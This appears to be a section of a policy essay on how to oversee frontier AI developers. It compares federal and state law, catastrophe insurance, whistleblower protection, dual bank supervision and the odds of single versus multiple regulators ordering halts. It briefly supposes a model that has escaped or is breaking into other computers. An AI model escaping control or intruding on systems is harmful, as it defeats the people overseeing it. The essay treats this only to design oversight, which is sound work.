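The best argument for a single federal law is that frontier models are national products. Fifty states could set conflicting requirements, few of them can hire enough AI experts, and only the federal government can check a model against classified intelligence. The best argument against overriding state laws is that Congress might put little in their place. State officials also don't answer to the president, so they could keep investigating a developer that the White House wanted to protect.

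Much of this conflict depends on the kind of law. A developer can send similar incident reports to several states with little extra work, but it can't easily train one model to satisfy two incompatible rules. Congress could set national requirements for the models themselves while letting states demand reports, protect whistleblowers and sue. It could also set a federal minimum that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, covers internal risk management, company governance and outside evaluation, and could serve as such a minimum.

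### Insurers and whistleblowers

An insurer loses money when its customer causes a disaster, so it has a reason to demand precautions. This matters most when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If the law made it insure the full amount, the premium would be at least $1 billion a year. A precaution that halved the risk could then save the developer $500 million a year instead of $50 million.

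Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, warns that insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's checks outweigh this effect. Insurers competing for customers may charge too little or accept superficial safety checks. Trout therefore wants the law to require cover for catastrophes and to encourage a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally one they own jointly. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it alone owned.

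Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the proposal has limits. The largest developers are worth more than $1 trillion, and an insurer could hardly promise to pay more than they could pay themselves. No payment would compensate for human extinction or a dictatorship. Insurance is better suited to large accidents after which someone can still make a claim. A jointly owned insurer would also be a single point of failure for the checks it provides, and it would have to discipline the companies that own it.

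Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has hidden from its auditors, but they take a serious personal risk. California's Act protects employees who report catastrophic risks if their job is to assess, manage or address critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. A programmer in another role who discovered a secret project might have to rely on more general laws.

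A whistleblower also needs to report to someone who can act. If an Anthropic engineer reported that executives were secretly training a model to obey them, a journalist could publish the claim, but only someone with access to the weights and training records could test it.

### Banks with two supervisors

American banking offers unusually good evidence on divided oversight. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and many alternate between the two on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how each supervisor treats the same bank. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014) found in *Inconsistent Regulators* that federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital relative to their risks.

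The second supervisor therefore corrected some of the first one's leniency. But because the supervisors alternated, a bank that faced a strict examiner one year could expect a gentler one the next, which Agarwal and colleagues thought could delay the bank in fixing its problems. Bank failures were more common in states whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues linked the difference in leniency to how much weight supervisors gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in their resources. They found no evidence that self-interest, such as the hope of a job in banking, explained the states' leniency.

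The fixed schedule mattered because it kept the banks from choosing their examiner. Other lenders could choose theirs by changing their charter. In 2007 Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Countrywide nearly collapsed within a year, and Congress later abolished the agency. AI developers that choose their own auditors have similar freedom.

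The comparison with banking has limits, because bank supervisors have decades of data on failures, while AI overseers have little experience of serious accidents. Regulators can also sell or close a failed bank in an orderly way, but there may be no orderly way to shut down a model that has escaped.

### One strong regulator or several?

Adding overseers makes it harder to hide a fault, provided they do not all overlook the same things. If one overseer misses 40 per cent of serious faults, three working independently would together miss only 6.4 per cent (0.4³). But if each relaxes because it expects the others to check, and so misses 75 per cent, together they would miss 42 per cent (0.75³), slightly more than a single careful overseer. Overseers are less likely to rely on each other in this way if each has a named task and one is responsible for anything left over. Safety staff who answer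 the same questions for five bodies also have less time to work on safety.

A single regulator avoids these problems, can act quickly, and doesn't have to compete with other agencies for the few available experts. But whoever controls it controls every developer. A president could use it to delay a company that had refused a military contract, and because the rules for testing new models are unpublished, such pressure would be hard to detect.

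The danger of dividing a power among several overseers depends on the power. If each overseer can inspect a developer and publish what it finds, someone who wants to hide a fault has to control all of them. Letting each one stop a developer on its own is riskier, because someone who wants to abuse that power needs to control only one overseer.

Suppose each overseer has an 80 per cent chance of ordering a halt when one is needed, and a 10 per cent chance of falling under the control of someone who would abuse its power.

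| Who can order a halt | Chance of a halt when one is needed (%) | Chance that someone can abuse the power (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 80 | 10 |
| Any one of three overseers | 99 | 27 |
| Any two of three overseers together | 90 | 3 |

Requiring two of the three to agree does better than a single regulator in both respects. This depends on the three being independent. If they all answered to the same president, they would do no better than one. A useful group might therefore include a federal agency, a state and a court.

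The best remaining argument for a single regulator is that several bodies take time to agree, and a model that is breaking into other computers has to be stopped quickly. The law could let one body order a short halt that lapses unless a second body confirms it, much as a judge can issue a temporary order before hearing the full case. If the limit were two weeks, a mistaken or malicious order would delay a developer for about as long as each of OpenAI's voluntary pauses in 2026.
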